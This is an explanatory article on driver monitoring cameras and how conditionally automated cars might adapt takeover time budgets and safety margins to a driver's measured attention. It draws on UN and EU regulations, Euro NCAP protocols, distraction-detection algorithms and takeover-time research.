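# Adapting Automated Driving to the Driver's Monitored Attention

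## Why a car would treat attentive and distracted drivers differently

Some cars can steer and hold their speed for long stretches but still rely on a person to step in. Many of these cars have a driver monitoring system, usually an infrared camera with software, that estimates where the driver is looking and whether the driver is alert. The car can use that estimate to sound a reminder or to change its own behaviour, for instance by handing the driving back earlier or leaving more room to the vehicle in front.

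Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h towards motorway roadworks with a closed lane it cannot handle, so the driver has to take over. If the driver has been watching the road and saw the first warning sign before the car signalled, they steer about two seconds after the signal. If the same driver is reading when the signal comes at the same spot, they have to put the reading down, look up, find the closed lane and check a mirror before steering. The car travels another 33 metres for each second of delay. With a camera on the driver, the car could signal earlier when the driver is reading. It is harder to decide whether it should also signal later when the driver is attentive.

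### What distraction means at Level 2 and at Level 3

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, most recently in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may attend to something else but must take over when the car signals. An early SAE summary table, *Automated driving*, has a column showing who monitors the driving environment at each level.

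At Level 2, reading breaks the rules of use. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rule for such systems, keeps the driver responsible throughout. The system must aim to detect the limits of what it can handle, but the manufacturer may leave some limits undetectable if it documents them and satisfies the approval authority that operation stays safe. A Level 2 car can therefore reach roadworks it cannot handle without warning the driver, so the driver has to keep watching the road. Above 10 km/h, the car must tell a driver who looks away to look back at the road after five seconds at most, and must escalate the warning within three more. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to bring itself to a stop within ten seconds of that escalation. These maximum times add up to 18 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres.

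At Level 3 the same reading is part of the design. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a system that drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. The driver becomes what SAE calls a fallback-ready user. In an SAE example given in FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a traffic-jam system meets emergency crews who are sending vehicles off the motorway. The system signals, and the person in the seat becomes the driver again.

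That person still has duties. The table of roles in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* requires the user to stay receptive to the car's request, and also to failures in the vehicle that affect the driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rule for Level 3 lane keeping, turns this into a test. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. A driver who reads will normally pass, and one who falls asleep should not. (Whether reading is legal is up to each country's traffic law, which the regulation leaves alone.)

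When the driver is distracted, a safeguard is therefore already missing at Level 2, whereas at Level 3 the safeguard will be slow and the car has to allow for the delay.

This problem doesn't arise in cars that never need a person to take over, and the law has begun to cover them. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules cover vehicles that can operate without a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT. A companion regulation is still pending. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 28 July, and it takes effect as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

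### The takeover timeline

In cars that do hand over control, the handover starts with a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. Regulation 157 calls it a transition demand. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines the intervals that follow.

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent. Some studies end the measurement earlier, when the hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject that measure because returning the hands is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time across takeover scenarios. The first deliberate input comes after the driver has made some sense of the road,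 and a distracted driver has more of that left to do when the request comes.

The time budget runs from the request to the point the automation cannot handle, assuming the car keeps its speed. The takeover buffer is what remains for the driver to act, which gives an identity:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Suppose the car asks the driver to take over ten seconds, or 333 metres, before a lane closed for roadworks. Monday's driver needs two seconds to take over, which leaves eight for changing lanes. Tuesday's driver needs five, which leaves only five. To give Tuesday's driver eight seconds too, the car would have to make the request 13 seconds, or 433 metres, ahead. Measured takeover times vary far more than in this example, and study averages range from under one second to almost twenty.

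After a handover, engineers can use the identity to calculate, by subtraction, how much time the driver had left. Before a handover, they can use it to set an adaptive time budget, one that suits the present driver and situation. They predict the takeover time, add a chosen buffer, and have the car signal that far ahead. The buffer absorbs errors in the prediction and spares the driver from acting in a rush.

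However, Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which drivers with longer budgets generally took longer to respond, so three extra seconds of budget will probably add somewhat less than three seconds of buffer.

### When nobody takes over

If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing itself safely to a stop. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses "fallback" for whatever completes the driving task once the automation stops operating. The fallback can be a person or, in more capable vehicles, the system itself.

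Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. It must escalate the signal within four seconds of the request. It may not begin the minimal risk manoeuvre until ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. During the manoeuvre, it aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², switches on the hazard lights, and stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere safer.

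For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, the car must make the request early enough for this sequence to finish before it gets there. At a steady 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in the ten seconds, then another 139 while braking, so it must make the request about 470 metres ahead. This is a time budget of roughly 14 seconds at that speed, however attentive the driver is.

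UNECE lists road construction among unplanned events, for which the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects them. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral dissertation at TU Delft, instead counts entering a construction area among planned, low-urgency takeovers. The car's options depend largely on how it learns of the roadworks. If a map or traffic feed reports the closure kilometres ahead, the car can adjust when it signals to suit the driver's attention. If the closure first appears at the edge of sensor range, the car cannot signal any earlier. Liang leaves sudden hazards out of the adaptive scheme for much the same reason, and assigns them to automatic fallback.

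### Handover timing and driving margin

Even when the car cannot signal earlier, it can drive more cautiously before the closure comes into view. It can therefore adapt both the timing of the handover and its driving margin, the safety reserve it keeps in ordinary driving through its following distance, its speed, and how early it warns or brakes.

Handover timing applies to Level 3, because a Level 2 car does not guarantee a request to take over. The driving margin exists at every level, including manual driving. SAE International excludes warning systems from its levels because they do not change who does the driving, and notes that vehicles at any level may have crash-avoidance features. Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, has its own rules on warnings and the driver's state.

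The regulations already allow some adaptation. For Level 3, Regulation 157 sets a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h regardless of the driver, so a car could keep a gap of 2 seconds (33 metres) while its driver reads. For Level 2, UNECE requires that the driver can always intervene safely, taking the driver's potential reaction time into account, and lists driver monitoring as one possible way to ensure this.

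The Level 3 rule requires adaptation in one small respect. The steering force needed to override the automation must vary with criteria that include the driver's attentiveness. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that the driver is looking at the road.

### The loop from camera to margin

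Liang describes the handover version as a closed control loop in which the system predicts the takeover time, sets the budget, measures how well the takeover went, and corrects its strategy for the next one. The same loop covers both kinds of adaptation if the car first senses attention, then predicts the driver's response, sets the budget or the driving margin, and observes the result.

Errors in each step carry into the next. On Tuesday the camera has to detect that the driver is reading, the prediction has to turn "eyes down" into roughly five seconds, and the budget has to grow by enough. Sensing is already difficult. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical specification for Level 2, divides driver readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and intention to intervene. A camera can show that somebody is in the seat with open eyes on the road, but any judgment about whether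 that person intends to intervene is a guess.

The last step may be the weakest in practice. Liang expects the estimates to improve as takeovers accumulate, which is reasonable for a whole fleet. But a single driver might take over only a few times a year, and rarely in a close call, so a car that learned only from its own driver would learn slowly about the cases that matter most.

### Adding margin and taking it away

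"Adapting to the driver" covers two policies, though people often describe it as one. The first keeps a safe baseline for everyone and adds margin when the driver is distracted. The second also takes margin away when the driver appears attentive. When the camera is right, both give a distracted driver more time. They differ a great deal when the camera is wrong, because only the second can leave a distracted driver with less than the baseline margin.

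The table continues the roadworks example with illustrative figures. The attentive driver needs two seconds to take over, and the driver who is reading needs five. The fixed budget is ten seconds, which according to Liang is also what Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers on the road. The first policy raises the budget to 13 seconds for a driver classed as distracted. The second does the same and also cuts it to seven seconds for a driver classed as attentive.

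| Driver, and how the car classes the driver | Buffer, fixed budget | Buffer, add only | Buffer, add and remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, classed attentive | 8 s | 8 s | 5 s |
| Reading, classed distracted | 5 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Reading, classed attentive (missed detection) | 5 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Attentive, classed distracted (false detection) | 8 s | 11 s | 11 s |

Under the first policy, a missed detection leaves a driver who is reading in the same position as in a car without a camera. Under the second, it leaves that driver with less than the simpler car gives every driver. A missed detection makes the car underestimate takeover time. According to Liang, an underestimate can lead to unsafe manoeuvres, while an overestimate reduces efficiency and comfort without much harm to safety.

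There is still a case for giving attentive drivers less time. If a takeover request comes very early, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore the next one, a danger that Liang and colleagues draw from earlier experiments. Their review suggests that outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the takeover time, then get worse once it becomes needlessly long. That point comes at a shorter budget for a driver already watching the road. Similar reasoning applies to warnings that sound too early for an alert driver.

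Regulation 157 leaves little room for the second policy in Level 3 handovers at events known in advance. A seven-second budget would be too short for the required ten seconds plus braking, unless the car slowed sharply first. The rules allow more use of the second policy in the driving margin, where a car may follow closer or warn later as long as it meets any minimum they set.

Whether a system seems to add or remove time depends on the baseline its designer chooses. A designer who starts from seven seconds and gives distracted drivers 13 can say that the system only adds time. One who starts from ten and cuts to seven for attentive drivers gives those drivers the same seven seconds. The important difference between policies is whether the shortest time budget is enough for a distracted driver whom the camera has missed. Researchers have used seven seconds most often for distracted drivers,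 but Liang and colleagues cite work questioning whether it would satisfy most drivers in real takeovers.

Better cameras will not catch every distracted driver, because some are looking straight at the road. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot currently directly assess cognitive disengagement, in which a driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere. Such a driver looks attentive, so a car that only adds margin for distraction leaves them at the baseline, while a car that also reduces margin for attentive drivers gives them the smallest margin it has.

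## How the car estimates the driver's attention

A car has to detect that a driver is reading before it can give them extra time. Dozens of times a second, software converts a camera image into a few measurements of the driver's head and eyes. A much simpler program turns these measurements into a running score of how attentive the driver has been. The choice of scoring rule alone can determine whether the same driver counts as attentive or distracted.

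### From an infrared image to head, gaze and eyelids

The camera usually sits behind the steering wheel or near the rear-view mirror, with infrared lamps beside it. People cannot see infrared light, so the lamps can light the driver's face at night without dazzling anyone.

The software starts by finding the face. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026), a research system for dashboard cameras, uses a detector that marks the face, both eyes and each iris, then calculates where the iris sits within the eye. The detector was trained on 2,200 images of 481 drivers and found 93 per cent of the faces, eyes and irises it should have. When it cannot locate the iris reliably, the system gives that input less weight and relies on the rest of the face.

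Software can work out the head pose, mainly as pitch (up and down) and yaw (left and right), from points such as the eye corners and the tip of the nose. Head pose shows when a driver has turned to talk to a passenger, but not when they keep their face forward and look down at a phone, so the software also needs the gaze direction.

Early researchers calculated gaze from geometry, according to *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026). An infrared lamp creates a bright reflection on the cornea. As the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to that reflection, and the offset gives the gaze angle. Many newer systems instead use a neural network to estimate gaze direction from an image of the face.

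Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the part of its crash-test rating that covers driver monitoring, requires systems to work for drivers whose upper and lower eyelids are 6 to 12 millimetres apart when awake. An alert driver at the bottom of that range has eyes no wider open than a half-asleep driver at the top. A single limit in millimetres would misjudge one of them, so the software has to compare each driver's eyelid opening with that driver's own normal. Euro NCAP also counts an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep, and a car may class the driver as unresponsive after six seconds.

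### How accurate the gaze estimate is

*LISA* (2026), a recent gaze-estimation model, had an average error of 7.05 degrees on 44,703 images of drivers. About a third of its estimates were off by more than 8 degrees.

An error of 7 degrees is about 9 centimetres at a distance of 70 centimetres, roughly as far as a centre screen is from the driver's eyes. That is usually accurate enough to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the driver's lap. Fifty metres up the road, the same error is about 6 metres, which is more than one lane. A camera with this accuracy could show that the driver approaching the roadworks was looking ahead, but not whether they were looking at the closed lane or the open one beside it.

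Another system projected the driver's gaze onto a video image of the road 1,920 pixels wide and missed by 187 pixels on average, about a tenth of the width. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) reports this figure but warns against comparing such studies directly because their data and measures differ. When the tracker loses the driver's head and returns no gaze, the paper's method forecasts where the driver is looking until tracking resumes. A forecast may help a car decide when to sound a reminder, but it is a poor reason to shorten a safety margin because it contains no new observation of the driver.

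Averaging over several images reduces random errors, but errors caused by the driver's glasses or an awkward camera position remain. Averaging also adds a short delay. In one Swedish test car, cameras measured gaze 42 times a second and software smoothed the measurements over 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 10 metres. The scoring rule adds a much longer delay, because a long glance away looks the same as a short one until enough time has passed.

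### The AttenD time buffer

That car used AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* (Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, 2009) describes it as a buffer that holds at most two seconds of attention. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the part of the scene that matters for driving, roughly the windows within a 90-degree circle ahead, and refills while the driver looks at that area. If the buffer empties, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

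Looking at a mirror or the speedometer doesn't drain the buffer for the first second, since drivers have to check them. The buffer starts refilling 0.1 seconds after any glance that has drained it, to allow for the driver's eyes refocusing and mind returning to the road.

Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds, at the road for half a second, and then at the phone again. The buffer falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during the first look at the phone. If it refills as fast as it drains, it rises to 0.9 while the driver looks at the road, and the second look at the phone empties it after 0.9 seconds. AttenD then classifies the driver as distracted, although neither glance has lasted two seconds.

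If the cameras can follow the head but not the eyes, AttenD uses the direction of the nose instead. It then treats the driver as attentive while the nose points roughly forward and no more than 22.5 degrees down, even if the driver is reading with their head up.

Kircher and colleagues gave the car to seven drivers, who covered about 4,350 kilometres each. AttenD judged them distracted 564 times per driver on average, or about once every eight kilometres, though the number varied greatly between drivers. It is difficult to say whether the drivers were that inattentive or the algorithm was too strict because, as Kircher and colleagues point out, there is no generally accepted measure of distraction against which to check a detector.

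Researchers have to judge for themselves how distracted a driver is. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status*, a Virginia Tech study, compared four buffer algorithms with researchers' judgments of how distracted 24 drivers were in video of everyday driving. The best algorithm used the specific places the driver looked and the car's speed. The study also found that better detection of very distracted drivers reduced accuracy elsewhere.

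Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2022) revised AttenD in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*. The new version, AttenD2.0, replaces the single buffer with several, so the attention it requires of a driver can depend on the situation. A driver approaching a junction, for example, needs to look to the sides as well as ahead. AttenD2.0 also accounts for drivers who switch repeatedly between the road and something else.

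### A counter that forgives quickly

*Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler approach, used in a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Iowa. The algorithm used only the direction of the driver's face, although the camera also measured gaze and eyelids. The supplier Aisin made the camera and partly funded the experiment.

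The algorithm learns the driver's normal face direction while the driver steers by hand, before the automation first takes over. It then measures how far the face has turned from that direction:

ρ = √( ((θ − θ₀)/10)² + ((φ − φ₀)/10)² )

Here θ and φ are the pitch and yaw of the face in degrees, and θ₀ and φ₀ are their normal values. When ρ is above 1, meaning the face points more than 10 degrees off centre, an inattention counter rises by one unit per second. When the face returns to within 10 degrees, the counter falls by ten units per second. The counter stays between 0 and 60. When it passes 30, the car issues an alert, at most once every 30 seconds. The counter also rises whenever the camera loses the face.

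Suppose a driver reads for 20 seconds, glances up for one second, and reads for another 20. The counter climbs to 20, drops to 10, and climbs to 30, the alert threshold. If the driver had looked up for two seconds instead of one, the counter would have dropped to 0 and reached only 20 by the end of the second spell of reading, below the threshold.

A driver can also avoid the alert indefinitely by looking up for one second after every ten seconds of reading. The reading adds ten units to the counter and looking up removes them, so the counter never passes 10 even though the driver is reading for ten of every eleven seconds.

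The leniency partly reflects the experiment. Gaspar and colleagues were imitating Level 3 and paid people to play a trivia game while the car drove, so a reminder every few seconds would have defeated the purpose. In a later section, the counter's output triggers an earlier warning before a handover. For that use, the system sets a time budget and has to estimate how much of the road the driver has taken in, whereas a good reminder system can leave alone a driver who glances up regularly.

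### Whether awareness returns in two seconds

The counter returns to zero once a driver has looked up for two seconds, even after 20 seconds of reading, so the driver then counts as fully attentive. In the roadworks example, the driver who is reading needs about five seconds to take over. If a takeover request came two seconds after this driver looked up, a car that cut margins for attentive drivers would give them the short budget.

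Kircher and colleagues' road data also suggest that two seconds is too short a time for the attention score to reset. They checked AttenD against a second measure, percent road centre, which is the share of gaze points within 8 degrees of the driver's most frequent gaze direction. Fully attentive drivers kept about 70 per cent of their gaze there. Ten seconds before AttenD classed a driver as distracted, the figure had fallen to about 40 per cent, and ten seconds afterwards it was still below the attentive level. So drivers tended to look back at the road in the middle of a longer spell of divided attention. The data come from only seven people, and where drivers looked is only weak evidence of what they understood.

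A more cautious scoring rule could require drivers to watch the road for longer after they have looked away for longer. The counter does this only up to its cap of 60. Drivers who have been reading for one minute and for ten minutes both start recovering from 60, and both return to zero after six seconds.

### What Euro NCAP counts as distraction

Euro NCAP gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring, 15 of them for detecting distraction. It defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road lasting between three and four seconds. A short distraction is a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. It ends only when the driver has looked at the road for long enough to interpret the situation fully, and manufacturers choose how long that is. They may also propose other ways of detecting repeated glances.

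Phone use, a form of short distraction, is hardest to detect when the driver holds the phone high on the steering wheel or in front of the windscreen, because they barely have to move their eyes off the road to read it. With a typical gaze error of 7 degrees, a car will struggle to tell this from ordinary driving.

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head towards an object, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. The test driver has at most 0.48 seconds to complete an owl movement and 0.16 seconds to complete a lizard movement. A system based on head pose alone, such as the Iowa counter, would fail the lizard tests.

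The warning for a long distraction may differ from the manufacturer's declared time by about 0.2 seconds, and the warning for repeated glances by about two seconds. Euro NCAP requires a faster response from collision warnings and emergency braking, which must become more sensitive within one second of the driver looking away. A car can therefore start adding safety margin well before it has enough evidence of distraction to justify interrupting the driver with a sound.

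### The EU rule on distraction warnings

Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, bus and lorry in the EU has had to warn distracted drivers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires an "advanced driver distraction warning", which it defines as a system that helps the driver to keep paying attention to traffic and warns them when they are distracted. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets out that the requirement applied to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024 and to all new vehicles two years later. On 8 July 2026, the Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirmed that it had taken effect for all new cars and vans.

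The regulation doesn't specify a technology, but it requires the system to monitor where the driver is looking, which in practice means using a camera. News reports such as n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) describe this as a requirement to fit cameras.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) contains the technical rules, which concentrate on looking down. The area that triggers a warning lies more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, and by default it excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree band around them. At 50 km/h or faster, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking there, and between 20 and 50 km/h after at most six seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 117 metres in 3.5 seconds. The car may take 1.5 seconds longer when something about the driver, the vehicle or the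 surroundings hampers the system, if the manufacturer has declared that limitation.

This makes the rule much narrower than Euro NCAP's. It does not require a warning when a driver stares out of the side window, reads a phone held up against the windscreen, or repeatedly glances down for two seconds at a time throughout a trip. The European Commission said it kept the scope narrow because the technology was immature and because drivers and seating positions vary.

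The table compares four rules for the same drivers at 120 km/h. In each row, the driver starts out attentive, and every glance away is down at a phone in their lap. The AttenD column assumes that the buffer refills as fast as it drains.

| What the driver does | AttenD | Iowa counter | Euro NCAP 2026 | EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look of 2.5 s | Distracted after 2 s | No alert | No warning | No warning |
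| 1.5 s down, 1 s up, repeated | Distracted after 3.9 s | No alert | Warning after about 16 s, if 1 s up does not reset the count | No warning |
| 10 s down, 1 s up, repeated | Distracted after 2 s | No alert | Warning after 3–4 s | Warning after 3.5 s |
| 40 s down, moving only the eyes | Distracted after 2 s, if it can track the eyes | No alert | Warning after 3–4 s | Warning after 3.5 s |

The EU approval test checks for missed detections. A test driver looks at points such as their knee, the glove box and the infotainment display, and the car fails only if it gives no warning for the same point on the first attempt and on two repeats. The rule also requires manufacturers to design the system to minimise false detections, but it sets no limit on them. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to make the system over-sensitive, and n-tv reported in July 2026 that the beeping was annoying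 car testers. Euro NCAP has its test drivers note needless warnings on public roads, and it can withhold the points from a system that drivers find seriously irritating.

The driver may switch the EU warning off, but it comes back on each time the car starts. The car may also switch it off automatically while Level 2 or Level 3 automation is running, if the automation has its own suitable driver monitoring. On a motorway with Level 2 engaged, the UN rule, with its five-second limit, can therefore replace the EU warning.

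The law also requires the distraction-warning system to work without identifying the driver. The system may keep only the data it needs, must delete them immediately after processing, and may not make them available to third parties. These limits may complicate the last step of the adaptive loop, in which the car learns from past takeovers, because a manufacturer could not simply use the system to collect gaze records across its fleet.

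The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) amended the distraction-warning requirements for small-series and special-purpose vehicles. In March 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

### Sunglasses, masks and different faces

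Early tests used drivers whose eyes were easy to track. Kircher and colleagues accepted only people without glasses, beards or heavy mascara. The EU test still allows a single test driver with no glasses, hat, mask or beard, but manufacturers must separately document that their system works for a representative part of the driving population.

Euro NCAP is more demanding. A system must work for drivers from 16 to 80 years old, for women and men from small to tall, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale to very dark. It must also work in light from 1 lux at night to 100,000 lux in full sun, and for drivers with beards, face masks or clear glasses.

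The system is allowed to stop working in several other conditions, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. These include very dark sunglasses, hats, thick eyelash make-up, a fringe over the eyes, and a hand at the top of the steering wheel. Dark here means dark at the infrared wavelength the camera uses, so sunglasses that look black to a passenger may let enough light through, while a lighter-looking pair may not.

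The manufacturer has to show all of this in a dossier, and laboratories check samples of it. For each warning and intervention test, the driver wears one accessory chosen at random. The track tests avoid driving straight towards or away from direct sunlight, although low sun is common on real roads and probably difficult for a camera.

Accessories can add little to the measured error. With *LISA*, a face mask raised the average error from 6.92 to 7.54 degrees, and accessories in general added 0.76 degrees. But these are averages over images, and a driver who always wears the same glasses will get the same error every day.

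When monitoring fails, an adaptive car still has to choose a margin. If it treats an unseen driver as distracted, as the Iowa counter does, an attentive driver in dark sunglasses gets a larger margin than they need. If it treats an unseen driver as attentive, it may reduce the margin for someone whose attention it cannot measure.

### What gaze cannot show

Even a perfect gaze estimate gives only a direction. Kircher and colleagues note that without information about the scene, the car cannot always tell whether the driver is looking at something relevant to traffic. For example, the driver may be looking through the windscreen at a billboard. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* addresses this by matching the driver's gaze with objects that an outside camera has identified. It also notes that researchers have not studied well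 enough how reliable gaze estimates are in real driving.

A driver can also look straight at an object, such as a warning sign, without registering it. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that gaze does not necessarily reveal the driver's cognitive state, and cite research on mind wandering. They still use gaze because long periods with the eyes off the road are among the greatest risk factors for crashes due to distraction.

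Mental load can show in a driver's gaze. People who do a listening task while driving tend to stare more at the centre of the road and scan less. An overview by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists an algorithm by Trent Victor that uses this concentration to detect cognitive distraction. According to Kircher and colleagues, Victor treated a percent road centre above 92 per cent as a sign of cognitive distraction, and set a warning for visual distraction when it fell below 58 per cent over one minute.

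The algorithm treats a driver who watches the road a great deal as possibly lost in thought, although watching the road is usually taken as a sign of attention. The upper threshold for this is hard to set. Ordinary attentive drivers scored 70 to 80 per cent in an on-road study but over 90 per cent in a simulator study, so a threshold that suits a real road could class many normal simulator drivers as lost in thought. An empty motorway might have a similar effect, since there is little to look at except the road ahead.

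Researchers have also looked for signs of mental load in the body:

- The pupil widens with mental effort, and a driver monitoring camera may be able to measure it. But it responds much more strongly to light, which changes whenever the car passes under a bridge.
- Heart rate tends to rise with mental load. It also rises with stress, caffeine and a hot cabin, and measuring it well usually takes contact with the skin.
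- Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is probably the most direct of the three. It is also the least practical for a driver on the way to work, and it may not be robust enough outside a laboratory.

Part of the difficulty is again that researchers lack ground truth for the driver's state. NHTSA (2022) describes a programme to distinguish drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, in which the team first had to define when each impairment was present in their data. Researchers can check a video for visual distraction, but to identify mind wandering they mostly have to ask the driver, and asking interrupts it.

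Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol gives points for detecting drowsiness and impairment from alcohol or drugs, but none for detecting a wandering mind. The European Commission plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 that will cover repeated short glances and other types of distraction, including cognitive distraction.

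## Predicting how long the driver will need to take over

After a car classes its driver as distracted, it still has to forecast how many seconds that driver will need to take over on the current stretch of road, and it must do this before it makes the request. Researchers have measured takeover times in well over a hundred experiments and know the averages fairly well, but they have had much less success forecasting how long a particular driver will take on a particular occasion.

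### How long takeovers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 129 studies of cars with Level 2 automation or above, almost all done in driving simulators. The studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most were near the short end of that range, with a long tail of slower ones.

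Each of the 520 figures in this collection is the mean or median for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, although Liang describes them as 520 takeovers. Individual drivers must therefore vary even more than these figures do.

The shortest and longest takeover times largely reflect how researchers set up the experiments. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car displayed a 60-second countdown, and drivers took over after about 20 seconds, though this does not mean they needed that long.

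Takeovers on real roads can be much faster. The review by Liang and colleagues covers 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' test drives in California, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in Zhang's collection. But the drivers were company testers whose job was to supervise the car, unlike an owner reading at Level 3, so their attention probably explains as much of the gap as the real road does.

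*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the newest real-road data, with recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. Takeover time in the usual sense can't be measured from these recordings, because many of the drivers took over without any request from the car. In about two thirds of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they did so before the automation switched off, so measuring from the switch-off would give negative takeover times.

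### What makes a takeover slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to isolate one factor at a time, then checked the results against differences between experiments. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect.

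Urgency makes takeover time harder to predict because drivers tend to respond more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers took 1.14 seconds on average with a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget. Takeover time therefore partly reflects how long drivers choose to take, and Zhang and colleagues want further research to separate motivation from ability. A model trained on handovers with long time budgets will probably overestimate how long the same driver needs in an urgent one.

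Ordinary driving shows a similar pattern. Wang and Zhou cite studies in which how quickly the vehicle ahead was looming affected when drivers started braking, and a fixed reaction time described their braking less well.

How much another task delays a takeover depends on whether it occupies the driver's eyes, ears, hands or mind. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts tasks by these demands. A phone conversation, which uses mainly the ears and mind, seems to add little time. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, younger drivers in light traffic took over in 2.58 seconds without a task and 2.76 seconds while talking on the phone. Across the experiment's six comparisons, covering two age groups and three levels of traffic, the conversation added about 0.15 seconds on average.

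Dense traffic added far more in the same experiment, raising the average by 0.9 to 1.0 seconds with or without the conversation, presumably because drivers had to find a gap before changing lanes. Zhang and colleagues cite two other experiments in which complex traffic slowed drivers down, but also one in which it did not.

In another experiment in the review, conducted in light traffic and without urgency, younger drivers who were reading needed an average of 3.61 seconds to take over, and older drivers needed 4.33. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual times around the average, was about 1.8 seconds in both groups. The five seconds assumed for the reading driver in the roadworks example is therefore longer than average but not unusual.

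The type of signal is the only factor the car's designer controls directly. Drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal and 1.88 seconds when the signal came with vibration. This half-second difference is more than three times the average delay caused by the phone conversation.

Because practice helps drivers take over, simulator results may be too optimistic for ordinary owners. Participants often take over many times in an afternoon after a training session, whereas an owner might do so only a few times a year.

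### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Two groups with similar average takeover times can have very different slowest members. A simple model illustrates this. Takeover times are skewed to the right, since nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. It needs only a median and a spread, σ:

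mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

99th percentile = median × e^(2.33σ)

Suppose, for illustration, that attentive drivers have a median takeover time of 2.0 seconds with σ = 0.4, and distracted drivers a median of 3.0 seconds with σ = 0.5.

| Driver | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Takes more than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 3.9 s | 5.1 s | About 1 in 1,150 |
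| Distracted | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 6.8 s | 9.6 s | About 1 in 22 |

Distraction raises the mean takeover time by about 1.2 seconds, or 41 metres at 120 km/h, and the 99th percentile by about 4.5 seconds, or 151 metres. It lengthens slow takeovers much more than typical ones because it raises both the median and the spread.

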